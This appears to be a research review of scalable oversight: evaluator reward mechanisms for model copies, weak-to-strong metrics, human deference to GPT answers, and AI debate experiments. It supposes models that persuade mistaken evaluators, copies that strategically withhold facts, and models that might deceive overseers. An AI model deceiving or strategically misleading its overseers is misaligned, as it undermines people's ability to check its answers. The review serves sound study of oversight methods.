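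This resembles Hanson's payment, except that it uses the evaluator's final belief instead of the outcome. Ignoring costs, if one copy reveals only the claim and another adds the context, the first loses 0.047 and the second earns 0.092. The first copy would earn 0.044 if it revealed both facts itself.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first copy offers information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the later copies stay silent. Of all such offers, it picks the one that looks most valuable to the evaluator. The proof assumes that the evaluator reasons perfectly and that there is no fixed limit on the number of copies, since a fixed group might collude. If real evaluators still believe something false at the end, the mechanism will reward the copy that convinced them.

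Rewarding contribution can also fail with a perfect evaluator. In the paper's counterexample, the evaluator must choose between two options and initially favours the wrong one. The right choice is worth 1 more. One fact would change the evaluator's mind, and a second would change it back. Both cost little to produce, but a third fact, which shows that the second was misleading, costs 100. Spending 100 to gain 1 isn't worthwhile, so nobody will produce the third fact. The first copy can foresee that its fact would be rebutted and that the rebuttal would go unanswered, so it says nothing. The evaluator then makes the wrong choice, even though the first fact alone would have been enough to correct it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the loss can never exceed the cost of defending the truth, but they haven't proved it.

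### Performance gap recovered

A different line of research trains a strong model on answers from a weaker one, as a rehearsal for people supervising models more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual measure of success, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

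The ceiling is the same strong model's performance when it is trained on correct answers. If the supervisor is right on 60% of questions, the student on 72% and the ceiling model on 80%, the student has recovered 0.6 of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. This is a skill score that uses the supervisor as the reference and the ceiling instead of a perfect score.

A student that copies every answer, including the mistakes, scores zero, just like an advisor that repeats the consensus. But a student can also score zero without copying. Suppose the supervisor gets 40 of 100 yes/no questions wrong. One student repeats all 40 errors, while another corrects 20 of them and makes 20 new ones. Both get 60 questions right and score zero, but only the second adds anything to the supervisor's answers. When the second student and the supervisor agree, they are right 67% of the time, and when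 they disagree, each is right half the time. A positive score doesn't show how much a student copied either. The student that scored 0.6 made 28 errors, and either all or none of them could be the supervisor's.

To measure imitation, researchers should report what share of the supervisor's errors the student repeats and how many new errors it makes. Burns and colleagues tried to make the student more independent by adding a training term that rewards confidence in its own predictions. This might help the student resist bad labels, but it could also entrench its own mistakes. The two measures would show which had happened.

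The choice of reference matters here as well. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval alone, which peaked at 72.6% accuracy, and training on correct answers, which peaked at 77.3%. The judge itself solved 66.7% of the problems. Measured from that baseline, as in the original definition, debate recovered 76% of the gap and approval training recovered 56%. The 45% figure also favors approval training in one respect, because it uses that method's peak accuracy. Accuracy later fell, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't have known when to stop.

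### Checking the model or deferring to it

In all of these schemes, a person or a weaker model eventually has to judge an answer they couldn't have produced. Research on how to help these judges is called scalable oversight. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested some simple forms of help in two studies, using questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban.

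In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. GPT-3.5's answer was correct on three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was usually right. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they gave an initial probability, read an answer from GPT-4 (again right 75% of the time), and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check that answer.

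| Help | Model alone | Person with help |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-3.5 | 75% | 69% |
| Conversation and arguments for both answers | 75% | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 75% | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, research and a list of questions | 75% | 73% |

People in the first study would have done at least as well by accepting GPT-3.5's answers, although both kinds of help look successful compared with people's 55% accuracy before the conversation. The arguments for both sides made people more accurate when GPT-3.5 was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. But this result came from an exploratory analysis, and the same group's final probabilities had worse Brier scores.

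The second study is more discouraging because its participants had time and outside sources. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Many treated finding no contradiction as confirmation. If a search would expose one wrong answer in ten and never cast doubt on a right one, finding nothing should raise confidence in a 75% reliable model only to 77%. The lists of questions didn't help much with this. On the problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

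Earlier work had been more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. In a version of their paper published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. They did best on these questions when they didn't consult the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

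Answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest can let a person beat both their own score and the model's, even if they can't spot the model's mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, for about 40 correct answers, and a model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 20 and defers on the other 80, they will get 68 right. If the model improves to 95%, the same strategy gets 96, and its advantage over the model shrinks from 8 answers to 1. The evidence that people did this is indirect, because hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers. The pattern also didn't appear on reading-comprehension questions, where participants had no prior knowledge to use.

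An oversight method should therefore have to beat both the judge working alone and a judge who always defers to the model. The first comparison is needed because the judge may have known the answer already, and the second because accepting the model's answer unread might have produced the same improvement. A judge who answers what they know and defers on the rest can beat both baselines, so this strategy should be a third comparison wherever judges have relevant knowledge.

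Many experiments make the second comparison too easy because their baseline is "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time. Deferring to such a consultant gives 50% accuracy. In a harder version, open consultancy, the model argues for its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model.

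### Debates before judges who already have an opinion

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was clear among people with mainstream views but not statistically significant among the sceptics.

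Rewarding the consultant for every changed mind would have rewarded harm more often than help. The consultant corrected judges 75% of the time when it contradicted a wrong answer and misled them 51% of the time when it contradicted a right one. But the judges usually started out right, so it had more chances to mislead them, and it changed 71 right answers to wrong ones and 62 wrong answers to right ones. Rahman and colleagues say that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but judges switched sides in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant opposed them.

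*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people and unfamiliar topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy lowered it from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left more room for improvement. The percentages imply that this group had about 90 people, too few to reliably distinguish 57.6% from guessing. Combining several judges' answers in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%, but having the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve it.

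Carro and colleagues also used AI judges and gave some of them a true or false belief in their instructions. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy instead rose from 4% to 20%. It's unclear how well these results apply to real beliefs, since a model that sticks to a false belief may just be following its instructions.

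The study also allows a rough comparison between debate and deference. When not instructed to hold a particular belief, the five commercial models that served as judges were right on 85% to 93% of the claims before reading any debate. A person who adopted one of their answers would have done far better than the 57.6% that people achieved after reading arguments from a stronger model. Debate is meant to handle models that might deceive us, and deferring to those could be disastrous, but an experiment would have to include such a model to show that debate is worth the lost accuracy.

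When the judge is a weaker model, the benefit of debate seems to depend on the critic and the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debates about code and logic problems with checkable answers. Debate beat consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In two pairings where debate had no effect, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. A developer can test for both conditions on problems with known answers before using the judge's verdicts as a reward.
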